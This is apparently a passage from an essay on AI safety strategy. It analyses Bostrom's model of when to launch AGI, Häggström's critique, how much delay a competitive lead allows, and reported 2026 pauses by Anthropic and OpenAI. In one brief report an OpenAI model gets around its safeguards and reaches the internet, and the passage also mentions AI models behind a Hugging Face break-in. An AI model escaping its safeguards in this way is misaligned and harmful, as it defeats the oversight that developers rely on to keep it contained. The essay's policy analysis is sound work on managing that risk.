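Suppose the risk today is 20 per cent and safety work halves it every year, which makes r about 0.69. Bostrom's best wait is then 2.6 years. By that point the risk has fallen to about 3.4 per cent, and further work would reduce it more slowly than people would be dying of other causes. The best wait stays at 2.6 years if each future year counts for 3 per cent less than the one before, and falls to 1.9 if life after the launch is also twice as good.

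The speed of safety progress matters more. If the risk falls by only 10 per cent a year, the best wait is 8 months. If it falls by 1 per cent a year, developers should launch at once, because waiting achieves too little. Long waits are best when the risk is high and progress is moderate. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years.

In a fuller version, Bostrom divides time into phases. He expects moderate safety progress before AGI exists, because researchers cannot yet study the system that will matter. Once AGI exists, they can test it and use its abilities, so he expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. He expects progress to return to roughly its earlier rate for several years before becoming very slow.

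This pattern favours a short pause at the start of the productive phase. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent when AGI arrives, then falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for three months, 25 per cent for the next year and 5 per cent after that. With the same death rates, it is best to wait 15 months and launch at a risk of 11 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best wait is still 15 months, although the risk at launch is then 28 per cent. Once progress has slowed to 5 per cent a year, each further year of waiting harms existing people more than it helps them.

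Bostrom also finds that hurrying towards AGI can be worthwhile because it brings the productive phase sooner. In one example, developers who would otherwise reach AGI in five years do best to launch after 1.3 years, including any pause. His summary, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means moving quickly to AGI and then being prepared to slow down before full deployment.

Developers would not know the true risk in practice, so another version of the model includes safety tests. A system with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 20 per cent of the time. Developers launch soon if the tests go well and keep working if they do not. This typically leads to a launch within a year or two, unless the risk was high to begin with. The benefit depends on whether the people in charge would act on the results.

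Bostrom's model supports the idea that late time is the most useful, but its productive phase differs from the window because it begins when AGI exists, and by then AI may already be dangerous. The model places all the risk of an AI catastrophe at launch, so an AGI that a company keeps unreleased for 15 months cannot disempower anyone during that time. Bostrom includes a version in which the yearly death rate doubles once AGI exists, which modestly shortens the best pauses. But one of the AI models behind the Hugging Face break-in was still unreleased at the time. If an unreleased AGI could do something similar on a larger scale, developers would have to pause before building it.

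### Who counts, and what a bad pause can do

The short waits follow largely from counting only people now alive. If the aim were only to maximise humanity's chance of surviving, ordinary deaths would not count against waiting, but other threats to the species would. An earlier section put these at about 0.08 per cent a year, some thirty times lower than the death rate behind Bostrom's result. Using that figure in the same calculation, with a 20 per cent risk that halves every year, raises the best wait from 2.6 years to 7.4. If the risk instead falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 31 years. So people who accept every other number in the model can still want very different dates if they disagree about the value of future generations.

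Bostrom's analysis counts only existing people, though he does not claim that only they matter, and he left the wider analysis for later work. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, called this restriction a kind of deniability clause because he thinks it lets Bostrom publish a case for rushing and then disown it as a mere calculation. Häggström also argues that the model leaves out most of what people want. Many care about future generations, and he doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Finally, he objects that the paper never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a gamble.

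The charge of recklessness applies more to the paper's advice about the years before AGI than to its advice about what to do afterwards, since many of the cases include a pause. The points about preferences and consent are stronger, because better numbers would not resolve them. For example, calculating average life expectancy does not establish who has the right to risk everyone's life.

Other readers made similar objections and some new ones. Medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence, which would make waiting much less harmful. Bostrom tests this and finds that the best pauses become longer, especially if people place more weight on the distant future, but he does not estimate how likely such medical progress is. The model also treats death as the worst outcome, although a misused or badly aligned superintelligence could do worse than kill people. In the discussion that followed,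 he defended the restriction as one part of a more complicated moral view that is worth examining separately. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations.

Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early and achieves nothing visible, people may refuse to pause later, when a pause would help. A national security exemption could move the work into military programmes. Hardware could accumulate during the pause and create the overhang that Altman feared. A temporary ban could also become permanent, which Bostrom considers a great loss.

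He considers it less dangerous for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but it can't last longer than the lead, which he puts at a few months at most.

### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities, dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Such a policy is of little use in a close race, because no company has a clear lead.

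OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet. The company said this second pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

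In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and gain an extra year or two. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted better security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

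If the window were fully open, a six-week delay would add about 5,900 researcher-years in the example where people can use half of the AI output, nearly as much as six early years. But the window is open only for work that can be scored, and the delay is partial. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research runs continue and will make up part of the lost time. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if its security had not improved enough by January.

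The growing length of these pauses gives some support to Carlsmith's idea that restraint increases with practice, but the support is weak because both of OpenAI's pauses came after security failures and six weeks is still a small part of a one-year window. Anthropic's policy change in February is evidence against the idea.

Anthropic also introduced a rule that affects the window more directly. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on more capable AI. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the same article, adds that safety and alignment work may go ahead during this time. The rule gives safety research a head start with each such model, which would help prevent what Cotra fears, that AI will speed up capabilities research first.

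Fourteen days is a short head start, and researchers can keep using the previous model to improve capabilities. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of about 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend. If new models arrived as quickly as Claude Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5, a 90-day wait would keep capabilities research about one model behind safety research.

Such a law looks unlikely to pass soon. CBS News reported in September that Trump had said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, also disagrees with slowing down, and his company would sell fewer chips if developers trained fewer models.

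### How much time a lead can buy

A leading developer could keep building AI at full speed and give more of its AI labour to safety. Cotra thinks companies under competitive pressure will not do this, and an example shows why. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of a rival that progresses at the same speed. If the leader moves half of its AI labour to safety, and its progress on capabilities slows by half, the rival catches up after six months. By then the leader has given safety the equivalent of three months of its entire AI labour. If it moves all of its labour, the rival catches up after three months, and safety has received the same amount.

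The lead therefore limits how long a company can delay in total, whether it waits before the window or extends the window itself. After three months the rival would set the pace, and a more careful company would have less influence over what happened next. The company that slows down bears the burden but shares the benefit with everyone else. Cotra expected a one-month gap between the leaders, which would allow even less delay.

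Companies may still have financial reasons to slow down together. Each new model costs much more than the last, and Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, cited by UA.News, argues that investors could more easily see a path to profit if spending grew more slowly. Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, though a broker also recommended them that day. But antitrust law is an obstacle here too, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

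If the American companies did slow down together, their lead over Chinese developers would limit how long the delay could last. Amodei estimated that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In the example where half of the AI output is usable, adding that much time to a one-year window would raise the chance of success by about 4 to 7 percentage points, compared with 2 points for adding twelve years before the window. This assumes that the companies use the added time for safety and that Chinese developers do not speed up.

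The extra year or two that Amodei wanted would use up all of that lead and probably more, so it would need China's cooperation. Bostrom suggests that if the two countries were close to building dangerous systems at the same time, they could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centres were idle. Governments would have to negotiate the terms and train the inspectors beforehand, so people who want to delay inside the window still have a good deal to do before it opens.
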